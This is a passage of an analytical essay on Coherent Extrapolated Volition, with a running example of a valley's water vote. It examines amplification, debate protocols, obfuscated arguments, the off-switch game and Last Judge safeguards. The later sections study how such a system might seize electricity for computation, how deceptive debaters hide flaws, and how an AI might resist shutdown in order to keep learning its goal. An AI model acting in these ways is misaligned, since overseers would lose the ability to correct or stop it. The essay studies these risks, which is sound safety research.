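In all these experiments, researchers score a prediction against an answer somebody actually gave. The longest deliberation in the study by Evans and colleagues lasted eight minutes, and Ruth's year is more than 65,000 times as long. The survey studies tested whether a model could reproduce people's answers, not whether those people would still give the same answers after hearing the best arguments on each side. A twin with a perfect score would have predicted the answer Ruth gives now, and a system that knows everyone's preferences already has that answer.

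Dividing by people's consistency makes sense when the aim is to imitate them, because someone who gives a different answer two weeks later has probably just been careless or changed mood. CEV needs to distinguish those changes from changes that come from learning or thinking. If a researcher had surveyed Ruth in January and again in December, her new view of the valley would have counted as inconsistency. A model that correctly predicted her December vote in January would have been marked wrong if the researcher had compared its answer with what she said in February.

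## Using short human judgements in place of long deliberation

Ruth can't tell a system what she would conclude after a year of thought, but she can think for a day and report her conclusion. Several proposals try to reach the result of a long deliberation by combining many short judgements that real people could make.

### Consulting copies of yourself

Christiano describes one such proposal in *Implementing our considered judgment*. Ruth spends a few days on a question and can consult an oracle, a black box that immediately answers any other question she asks. Its answer is whatever she would have said after spending the same few days on that question, with the same oracle to help her. For example, before deciding how to vote, she could ask it whether an act can be wrong if it makes no particular person worse off, or which considerations she is likely to overlook.

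Call the oracle J, and let R[J] be the answers Ruth gives when she can consult it. If

J = R[J],

more reflection of this kind wouldn't change any of the answers, and Christiano calls J her considered judgement. The definition is circular, but he points out that a J with this property always exists if the oracle may answer at random.

The circle disappears if the questions get simpler at each step until someone can answer them without help. Suppose Ruth thinks for one day and asks ten questions. A copy of Ruth spends a day on each and asks ten questions of her own. Another copy takes each of those hundred questions and also asks ten, and the thousand copies at the bottom answer unaided. This tree has a depth of three and contains

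10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 consultations.

Including Ruth, 1,111 people have each thought for a day. If everyone who asks questions works for half a day before sending them and another half day after the replies arrive, Ruth has her answer in four days.

| Depth of the tree | Consultations | Total thinking time | Time until Ruth answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,110 | 3 years | 4 days |
| 6 | 1.1 million | 3,000 years | 7 days |
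| 10 | 11 billion | 30 million years | 11 days |

The tree saves time because the copies work in parallel, but simulating every copy would take as much computation as simulating one person for the same total time.

Christiano saves computation by never running the tree. He assumes a very good prediction program and gives it a log of questions with Ruth's answers. When a new question comes in, the program usually predicts what she would say. One time in a hundred, the real Ruth spends a few days on the question, consulting the program as her oracle, and her answer goes into the log. If the predictions are perfect, they match her considered judgement. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes describes a version called amplification, which builds the tree in stages. One model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks, a second learns to imitate a person who can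 hand tasks to the first, and so on.

If the questions in the log were random strings, nearly all would be gibberish, and a program could predict 99.999% of the answers correctly while getting every real question wrong. Christiano therefore has the program predict which questions Ruth will ask and trains it on those.

This gives the designers real answers to compare with the predictions. They have no such answers for a thousand-year deliberation. But the real Ruth checks only one step at a time. Suppose she asks the program whether a wrong needs a victim, and it answers yes when careful thought would have led her to say no. She may reason correctly from that answer to free pumping, and her conclusion will match the program's prediction.

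Mistakes can also add up. If each of the thousand copies at the bottom is wrong one time in a thousand, and the conclusion needs all of them to be right, it will be right only about 37% of the time. Putting each question to three copies and taking the majority answer would raise this to 99.7%, but only if copies of the same person made independent mistakes. Christiano compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where the result depends on whether checking removes more errors than it introduces. His intuition is that careful checking would remove more than it introduces.

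He also imagines an answer that works like a virus, so that anyone who reads it repeats it as her answer to whatever question she is considering. An oracle that always gave this answer would satisfy J = R[J]. He thinks this extreme case is unlikely, but expects milder surprises to become more plausible when people search through every possible answer or ask questions that lead back to one another.

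Christiano himself also raises the objection that a four-year-old who consulted copies of herself would still have nothing sensible to say about political economy. He replies that adults know to ask how they should approach a question, and that a few days is long enough to use the answer. Perhaps adults have crossed a threshold beyond which more consultation keeps helping. This is plausible for chess, where an adult could play perfectly by asking whether each move wins. Nobody knows whether ethics has such a threshold, or whether adults have crossed it.

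### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge, who rewards the one that gives the most true and useful information. In one example, the systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if both sides always make their strongest move, the side that wins it would also win if the judge considered every other line. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

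To analyse this mathematically, the three researchers replace the judge with a fast program. If one system shows the program a proposed solution, the program can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If two systems debate, the program can solve any problem in PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, though the computation may take any length of time. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it also includes much harder problems.

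Counting primes shows how this works. Alice says how many primes there are below a number near 10³⁰, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. She then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 100 halvings, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

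Alice and Bob could use the same method to settle a dispute about how a simulation of Ruth's thousand years of deliberation would end. At one step per millisecond, the simulation would have about 3.2 × 10¹³ steps, so halving the disputed stretch 45 times would narrow the dispute to one step.

The theorem assumes optimal play, which means both debaters always find their best move, however much computation it takes. To say which half of the simulation is wrong, Bob has to know what state Ruth would be in after 500 years. The obvious way to find out is to simulate her for 500 years, so the debaters still have to do the long computation that the judge avoids.

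Chance events cause a further problem because Alice could choose them so that each step looks plausible but the ending is extremely unlikely. The designers could fix all the chance events in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

### An argument instead of a simulation

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) reduce the honest debater's work to polynomial time, even if her opponent has unlimited computing power. In their version of debate, Alice proposes an answer and writes out an argument for it, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and people judge that step. A constant number of human judgements is enough if people could confirm the answer by checking the whole argument, however long that took.

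This is more promising for CEV. Alice doesn't have to simulate Ruth's year if she can find an argument for rationing that would survive a complete check. But the argument must exist in a form people can check. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, which the researchers admit may be assuming too much. The digital twins whose answers correlated at only 0.2 with people's own were far less accurate than this.

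A "constant" number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. In the protocol for uncertain human judgements, the number grows with the square of K, which measures how much a small shift in people's judgements could shift the conclusion. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis would presumably show that fewer are enough. If a verdict depends on 20 points, and changing any one of them would reverse it, K is about 20 and the protocol needs about 400 times as many judgements.

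A judge who can check a step exactly needs very little information. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge has to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits for a computation done by a circuit of m logic gates. Ruth's thousand years take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Even at 10,000 gates per operation, or 3 × 10²⁹ gates in total, the judge would read only about 100 bits, roughly a dozen letters of text. But Alice would first have to write down the output of every gate.

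### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on trials of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Barnes and Christiano had no solution to it.

A quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors, which may be too hard to find. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose. Ruth was in a similar position during the months when her friend's argument bothered her but she couldn't say why.

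*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they argue about that claim in the same way. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she splits that claim into ten in the same way, the error falls to about one point.

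The paper proves that Bob can do this, on average, with effort comparable to Alice's. The bound on his effort includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims at each level. That factor is about a billion for ten claims, so the method suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time.

But Bob can also defeat a sound argument by giving many of its claims low probabilities. An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if she knows the answers to her own claims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice argues that most studies support it. Her argument has ρ = 4, because a fair number of the studies could be wrong without changing the majority. A chain of ten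 claims that must all be true has ρ = 10. In a debate with d levels, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With three levels, this is 1/256 for an argument like the one about the drug and 1/10,000 for one made of ten-claim chains.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 version corrects. Bob can defeat a false argument without stability, so the debate is still safe without it, but it may reject true conclusions. Ruth's condemnation of torture rests on many considerations, so it would probably survive. Her vote on the water is less secure, since a single analogy between the valley and a poisoned well was enough to decide it.

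### Testing debates on questions with known answers

Irving and colleagues tested a simple form of debate with images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a program that identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit at the start.

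Debates in words have had less consistent results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs, so that existing knowledge wouldn't look like an effect of the debate. Human judges became more accurate, but weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though chance might explain the fall (p = 0.068). The difference between human and model judges matters for schemes like Christiano's, in which a model has to stand in for the person most of the time.

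*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a much larger effect. When a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, debated with a more capable one, GLM-5.1, the measured accuracy of their decisions rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. The paper doesn't treat this increase as evidence that debate improves judgement, because the software recorded a vote for option A whenever it couldn't interpret a model's first reply, and didn't record how often this happened. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that strong language models used as judges can match people's preferences more than 80% of the time, but favour longer answers, their own answers and answers in particular positions.

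### Could a day's judgement replace a year's?

Irving and colleagues point out that someone convinced that debate can settle whether a picture shows a cat or a dog might still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether people can be talked out of mistaken moral feelings. CEV requires more than that, because its definition also has people become more like the people they wish they were and grow up together.

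Debate could still work if a moral insight is much easier to recognise than to reach. Ruth needed a year to realise that she objected to there being a valley full of thirsty people, whoever they are. That objection fits in one sentence, and if a debater had put it to her in January, she might have agreed the same evening. Similarly, students learn in weeks moral arguments that took philosophers centuries to develop.

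Some changes of character might be just as quick. Fred already believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, so a debater might only have to show him that he hates Steve. The tree could also allow for other people's influence. Christiano lets the person consult friends, and designers could include Ruth's neighbours alongside her copies.

The opposing case applies the objection about the four-year-old to character instead of intelligence. Although the copies of Ruth in a tree of depth six do 3,000 years of thinking between them, each one starts as she was in January and stops a day later. They can pass their conclusions up the tree, but not the unease that kept Ruth thinking about her friend's argument for months. If people become kinder by spending years looking after someone, no copy will become kinder in that way. A tree of Freds who all hate Steve might produce persuasive reasons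 for killing him. Adding the neighbours doesn't solve this, because people who grow up together change one another over years, while the people in the tree only exchange questions and answers.

How serious this is depends on what Yudkowsky called distance. If the distance is short, Ruth only needs the right explanation, and debate is a good way to find it. If she would first need a long education, the copies could divide the material between them, as people might split up the work of checking a long proof, with nobody understanding all of it. That works if each piece is right or wrong on its own, but not if a person has to take in the whole before her feelings about it change.

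A defender of the tree could say that it needn't reach the same answer as Ruth's year, because it is a different definition of idealised deliberation. Christiano offers considered judgement as a definition and says we are free to define terms however we like. On that view, the tree would not be mistaken if it favoured free pumping and Ruth's year led to rationing. But the designers would have to persuade people to accept the tree's answer, and someone who hopes to become kinder has a reason to prefer the judgement of the person she would become.

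Designers could compare short judgements with long deliberation on a small scale. Volunteers could spend a year on a set of moral questions while similar people judged debates on the same questions in a day. The debate results would probably predict many of the changes of mind that came from hearing a new fact or argument. They seem much less likely to predict a change of mind in a volunteer who had spent that year caring for a dying parent.

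## How a system that pursues CEV would have to be designed

Models, debates and short judgements can give a system evidence about a verdict, but the system will usually have to act before it knows the verdict. Choosing whatever people would most probably approve of is a bad way to act under this uncertainty.

### A plan to fill the wells

Suppose the system could save the valley's groundwater by filling the deepest wells with concrete. Nobody could reopen them. Carrying out the plan gains 10 points if idealised deliberation would approve of it and loses 100 if it wouldn't. The system gives an 80% probability that the verdict is approval. It can act now, wait, or spend 1 point on computing the verdict and then act only if the verdict is approval:

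act now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

wait: 0

compute first: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7

The system shouldn't carry out the plan without checking, even though the plan is probably fine. With these stakes, acting unchecked is better than waiting only if the probability of approval is above 100/110, or about 91%. Checking is the best choice when that probability is between 10% and 99%. Below that range, approval is too unlikely to justify a check, and above it, a mistake is too unlikely.

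So far we have assumed that the computation always gives the right answer. The table shows what happens if it does so only some of the time, whichever verdict is correct.

| Accuracy of the computation | Probability that a plan it approves is acceptable | Value of computing first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 7 |
| 90% | 97% | 4.2 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.4 |
| 70% | 90% | −1 |

In the last row, even a favourable result leaves the probability just short of 91%. The system would wait whatever the result, so it would lose a point getting a result that couldn't change its decision.

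More computation can reduce the effect of noise. Suppose the system repeats the 90% computation whenever the first run approves, and acts only if the second run also approves. If the runs make independent mistakes, the value rises from 4.2 to about 4.5. If they share all their mistakes, the second run catches none of them and the value falls to about 3.5.

The computation may also require too many resources. If it uses more than 8 points' worth, waiting is better, even if the computation would be perfect. Simulating all of humanity for a thousand years would take far more resources than anyone has. The verdict may also be indeterminate, in which case no amount of computation will settle it.

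The size of the possible loss is also uncertain. If filling the wells wrongly would lose 30 points instead of 100, acting now would be worth 8 − 6 = 2 points, which is better than waiting. How bad that mistake would be is also a question for idealised deliberation, so the system has to estimate the 100-point loss as well as the 80% probability.

### Keeping options open and asking people

Waiting usually does some harm, because the farmers keep pumping. If waiting loses 15 points, filling the wells, at −12, is better than waiting. Computing first is still worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 − 1 = 4, if the system can finish before the water runs out.

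The system may do better with a different plan. Suppose it could lock the wells for a year, gaining 3 points if the verdict is approval and losing 5 if it isn't. This is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 points on average, so the system can do it without computing the verdict. At the end of the year, it can still fill the wells or unlock them.

The chance to learn more later affects whether the system should act now. Suppose it is 95% sure of approval and can't compute the verdict this year, but will be able to next year at a loss of 1 point. Filling the wells now is worth 4.5 points. Waiting and then computing the verdict is worth 8.5, minus whatever the delay itself loses. An irreversible plan therefore has to be better than waiting for the verdict, which is a much higher standard than being better than doing nothing.

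The system can also get evidence by asking real people, which takes few resources. Suppose asking the groundwater board reduces the value by 0.1 points, its members judge the plan correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the computation's. If the system asks them first and runs the 90% computation only if they approve, the value is about 4.6 points, compared with 4.2 for the computation alone. The board might also notice something missing from the model, such as a family that has no other source of water.

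### Why an uncertain system might gather resources

The value of better information creates a hazard, because it gives a system that pursues CEV a reason to acquire better computers. In the case of the wells, a perfect computation is worth up to 8 points and a 70% accurate one is worth nothing. A system that had only the less accurate computation could therefore gain up to 8 points from better computers, or up to 8 million if it had a million such plans to assess. It could have that many, since its goal covers everything that humanity might do.

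Before it has found any verdicts, the system can work out that computers, energy and control over other people's decisions would help it find them and carry them out, whether they favour rationing or free pumping. It could leave every question about the water open, as a cautious system should, and still take over the valley's power supply to work on the answers. This worry was one of Christiano's reasons for changing his definition of utility in 2021.

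A system with sensible beliefs would count seizing people's electricity as a loss, since people don't need a year of thought to object to it. But a maximiser weighs losses against gains. If it estimates that taking the electricity loses 50 points and that the extra computing power would settle ten questions worth 8 points each, it takes the electricity. Whether it behaves well then depends on its estimate of how strongly people would object, and the more it expects to gain from computing, the less room there is for error in that estimate.

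### Listening for "no"

Yudkowsky proposed several safeguards in 2004 that don't rely entirely on the system weighing downsides correctly. One is that the system should need less agreement among people's extrapolated volitions to prevent something than to bring it about. It should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Spread, muddle and distance should all weaken a "yes" faster than a "no".

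He gives the example of an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

The wells case has a similar asymmetry, because a 10% chance of disapproval is enough to rule out filling them unchecked. An ideal maximiser would reach this conclusion by weighing the stakes, without a separate rule. The rule is useful because a real system's probabilities may be wrong. If the system is 95% sure that plans like this one are acceptable but only 80% of them are, it expects to gain 4.5 points per plan but loses 12 on average.

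The rule is harder to apply when people would object to both options. "Don't drain the valley" and "don't ruin the farms" both sound like a "no". Heeding a "no" can also require the system to interfere in people's affairs. In the cheesecake case, it would have to stop people from doing something they had chosen to do. The designers would need a neutral way to decide what counts as preventing an outcome, and there may not be one in the water board's case.

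### Failing where people can see it

Yudkowsky wanted a young system not to act on its best guess, as a maximiser always would, when spread and muddle were too high. Instead, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

He describes two ways this might happen. If human moral judgement depended on powers that only carbon-based brains have, the system would find that it couldn't predict people's judgements, and the project would fail early without harming anyone. Or the system might learn to predict people very well, and then predict that they wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them, in which case it should also stop.

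The safeguard works only when the system can detect the problem. If it ran many simulations of Ruth and they disagreed, it would stop. But if its model left out her unease, every simulation could give the same wrong answer, and the system would find no spread. The rule would also withhold help on many of the questions where people most want it, because those questions have high spread. For example, the system would hand the vote on the water back to the board.

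### A first draft that writes its successor

Yudkowsky expected programmers to start with an approximate definition of extrapolation, which would need to be good enough for the system to follow one very complicated instruction: "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." The result might be a better way to extrapolate volitions, a constitution, or something that isn't an AI at all. If people's volitions opposed having volitions carried out, the system would replace itself with something they wanted or shut down.

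This means the designers don't have to settle everything in advance. For the same reason, Yudkowsky wanted to keep appealing but inessential features out of the first version. For example, he would like to live in a world governed by a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, but that is a guess about what people want. Removing such a guess once it is built in may be harder than adding it later.

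The plan also makes the system depend on one verdict, about what should replace it, rather than many about wells and farms. That verdict may be harder to compute than any of the others. It resembles the question about a safe AI's code that Fred the hunter-gatherer couldn't yet answer. Different first versions might also lead to different successors, each the best by its own standards. Yudkowsky accepted this, as long as people ended up somewhere good.

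Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the influence rules before he finished the essay. He realised that he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a pleasant world to live in. Rules that require wide agreement before anything changes may suit a pleasant world, but they would make it hard to replace the programmers' first attempt. He observed that if people have to compromise on how to get rid of compromise, they will almost never get rid of it. He therefore suggested that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the first version completely, and that the first version should include the influence rules only if they didn't interfere with this power.

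The worry about getting stuck is reasonable, but the change takes away protection when it matters most, because a successor based on a mistaken extrapolation could remove the rules that might have exposed the mistake. Yudkowsky left the contradiction in the published essay to show that he was still working on it, and added that in 2005 he might scrap CEV entirely.

### The Last Judge

Someone could review the predicted outcome before the system acts. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who sees it and returns a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Arbital suggests that the judge might sit in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that no other information gets out.

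The secrecy is meant to stop the programmers from adjusting the system until they like its output. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV system and are horrified that its output includes no glorious deaths in battle. They lose the benefit of having asked if they correct this, but if they refuse on principle to look, an error in their program may turn their world into paperclips.

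Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining Americans in 1800 seeing the year 2000. Some would have been appalled that slavery had ended, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify us, so a judge has to distinguish moral progress from disaster when both may look disgusting. In one of his cases, the system gives infants private universes because their individual volitions don't include growing up human. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads the learned justifications, and must decide whether to shut the system down. Yudkowsky doubts that he could write ten such questions and get all ten right.

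Even a poor judge might be worth having. If the whole project has the same odds and stakes as the wells, running it unchecked is worth −12. A judge who rejects half of all good outcomes and 90% of bad ones raises this to 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2. But a search that produces siren worlds would produce ones she approves of, so her accuracy would be much worse than 90% in the cases where it mattered. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a Last Judge would be necessary, and thought it would be hard to set one up safely.

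Arbital also describes a check that uses extrapolation instead of a person. The system extrapolates everyone's volition, then separately extrapolates the volitions of the people who contributed to the project. The extrapolated contributors can only accept or reject the first result. If they reject it, the system extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. The extrapolated contributors vote again, and if they still reject the result, the system shuts down. This would protect against the possibility that most people, however wise they became, would happily keep slaves. But it requires as many as three intractable computations instead of one, and a flaw in the method of extrapolation would probably affect all of them.

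### Would uncertainty make a system accept correction?

Most of these safeguards assume that the system will let people stop it. A maximiser usually has a reason not to, since it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal could change this.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that is meant to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain how much utility, U, an action would give her. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. If she allows exactly the actions with U ≥ 0, waiting is never worse than the other two options. If the robot also assigns some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly better.

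*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks her, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

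The result depends on Alice knowing what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises as U rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is attractive when the robot is very uncertain and her choices track U closely, but not when the robot is fairly sure and she is unreliable. The paper's example of the second case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

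*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion when people communicate their preferences imperfectly. The robot then leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

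Human unreliability is a much bigger problem under CEV. Ruth isn't the authority on what she would conclude after a thousand years of deliberation in the way that Alice is the authority on whether she would like the hotel. If the system is 95% sure that the verdict on the plan for the wells is approval, it does better by asking Ruth than by acting alone only if she judges such plans correctly more than about 66% of the time. If it is 99% sure, that threshold rises to about 91%. Ruth may not be that reliable, since she couldn't decide how to vote in January. Every living adult is in something like the toddler's position compared with people who have deliberated for centuries.

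The assumption that the system knows everyone's preferences makes this worse. In the off-switch game, the robot learns something new about the person's preferences from her decision. A system with a complete record of Ruth could already predict a lot about when she would reach for the switch. It would still learn from her decision if she had done some thinking that it hadn't managed to simulate, as she has by December. But this gives the system a weaker reason to defer than the robot has in the game, and the reason gets weaker as the system's computers improve.

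Neth adds that the argument for deferring depends on the robot being certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, it can sometimes be rational for it to refuse free information. Exact updating is NP-hard in general, so a sophisticated system would have good reason to doubt that it will always update correctly. Some agents that care especially about worst cases also avoid information, because it might mislead them.

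A small amount of noise can remove Rob's incentive to ask. Suppose the hotel's value to Alice is between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Rob hears her answer correctly. If he mishears it with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so he should book without asking if he mishears her more than about 1.2% of the time.

### Learning enough to stop deferring

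A system that would rather let people correct it than act on its present guess may still have a third option. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of several utility functions is right but expects people's behaviour to reflect the right one. When its programmers approach the shutdown button, the AI concludes that the one it had thought most likely is wrong. Two equally likely candidates remain, and it cannot satisfy both.

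Suppose an AI doesn't know which candidate goal is right, and a compromise between the candidates would be worth 40 points. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right goal less efficiently than it could and achieve 60, so it prefers shutting down to compromising. But it has a reason to resist shutdown, because it could then study people until it knows which goal is right and achieve 100.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a sillier version, in which an AI built to serve human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It isn't quite sure what that colour is and might watch people closely to find out, but nothing it learns about colours will make it reconsider making paperclips.

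One reply is that the AI may be right to resist. If its definition of the goal is correct and its beliefs are sensible, staying on leads to a better result by people's own standards. Arbital accepts something close to this. If designers could specify uncertainty that reliably led to the right values, they could give it to the AI and let it improve itself at any speed. But they want an off switch in case they have got the definition wrong. An AI whose definition leads to the wrong values after all its learning will resist correction just as if it had started with those values.

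Arbital's argument suggests that intractability is unlikely to keep a system deferring to people, even if the system never finishes learning about a verdict it can't compute. Once the AI decides that it can't usefully learn any more, it weights each candidate by its probability and maximises the average, which is a fixed goal like any other. It has no reason to defer to people who can't resolve its remaining uncertainty.

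The designers want an AI that treats an attempt to shut it down as evidence that its whole way of reasoning about its goal is flawed, and will stay flawed even after it takes that evidence into account. Arbital compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. It offers the comparison as a direction for research, and doesn't claim that anyone has turned it into a design.

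### A limited AI first

Designers could postpone these problems by building something less ambitious first. Arbital recommends that a project's first advanced AI carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger from AI, and that CEV wait for the second. According to Arbital, a CEV system would probably need several layers, because terms such as "know more" are too complicated to program directly. CEV would run on top of a system that understands what its instructors mean, which would run on top of one that learns goals. Getting all of these layers right on the first attempt seems unlikely.

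In the valley, a limited AI might find leaks in the pipes. People would almost certainly still approve of mending a leak after a thousand years of deliberation, so the system has nothing to gain from computing their verdict. It also has less reason to gather resources, provided that its goal is actually limited to the pipes. Meanwhile, the repairs would give people more water and more time to deliberate for themselves.

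The drawback is that somebody has to choose the task, and the choice will reflect what a few people want now. Those people might also never build the second AI, or might use the first to stop anyone else from doing so. Arbital's answer is for people to agree in advance on what comes next. Agreement may be easier before anyone knows what CEV would recommend, because nobody can yet tell whether they would lose by it. The agreement would still need some way to bind people who had since acquired a very powerful machine. A limited AI also wouldn't tell the board how to vote this year.

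### A floor of honesty, accuracy and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree with Yudkowsky that AI shouldn't simply follow people's present preferences, but they would replace those preferences with something easier to check. The AI's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints that it may not violate to get a better result. If it can't help within those constraints, it declines.

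Critics object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its standard of correctness is still what people would want, and finding that out requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. By contrast, researchers can test a forecast against what happens, and can test an AI's honesty by comparing the confidence it expresses with the probabilities it assigns internally. Critics also point out that CEV needs accuracy and competence anyway, since a system can't work out what we would want "if we knew more" unless it can tell what is true.

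An honest system could forecast for the board how long the water would last. If it gave a 60% probability that Ruth would eventually favour rationing, it would have to report 60%. It also couldn't mislead her for her own good. Kazeev and Phan's constraints rule that out whatever anyone would want, but they note that a CEV system would mislead her if it concluded that idealised people approved of benevolent deception.

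But the constraints don't determine how to vote. Kazeev and Phan give growth against conservation as an example of a legitimate disagreement that no external test can settle, and the vote on the water is almost the same disagreement. They think the AI should present the range of reasonable views, but Ruth has already heard them.

The constraints are somewhat controversial too. Kazeev and Phan admit that they defend them from within a particular tradition, and that today's systems will have to compromise on how strictly they apply honesty. They use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that an AI shouldn't help people bribe officials, fabricate evidence or otherwise undermine predictable rules. Some governments require AI systems to endorse particular claims, and if a claim is false, the developer has to break one of the constraints or leave the market. A designer who fixes the constraints permanently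 also assumes that people would never, on reflection, want to change them, though this assumption seems fairly safe for honesty.

### Many goals instead of one

Other critics don't want a single goal for all of humanity, extrapolated or not. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the people affected by an AI should negotiate the standards it has to meet. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish, but would let individuals and communities decide what flourishing means for them. They recommend many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one institution that every moral decision has to pass through. They also distinguish an AI that holds a person to her long-term goals at her request from one that chooses the goals and imposes them on her.

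Giving each community its own system is attractive because nobody has to compute a verdict for everyone. If one community's system misjudges what its members would want, people elsewhere can see the result and do something different. People also change their minds by living and arguing together, which would be hard to reproduce in a simulation of their deliberation.

Kazeev and Phan object that a fair negotiation between parties with bad enough values may simply endorse those values. Yudkowsky objected to starting with the most decentralised version, in which an AI follows each individual's volition separately, though he was willing to end up with it. A collective system could decide to hand everything over to individuals, but separate individuals would have no way to redesign the rules by which they affect one another, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

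His objection applies less to communities that can renegotiate with each other, which is closer to what Laukkonen and colleagues have in mind. But the farms in the valley all draw on the same water, so they can't each follow their own policy. Someone has to set a limit for all of them, and the people who will live there in a hundred years can't take part in the negotiations.
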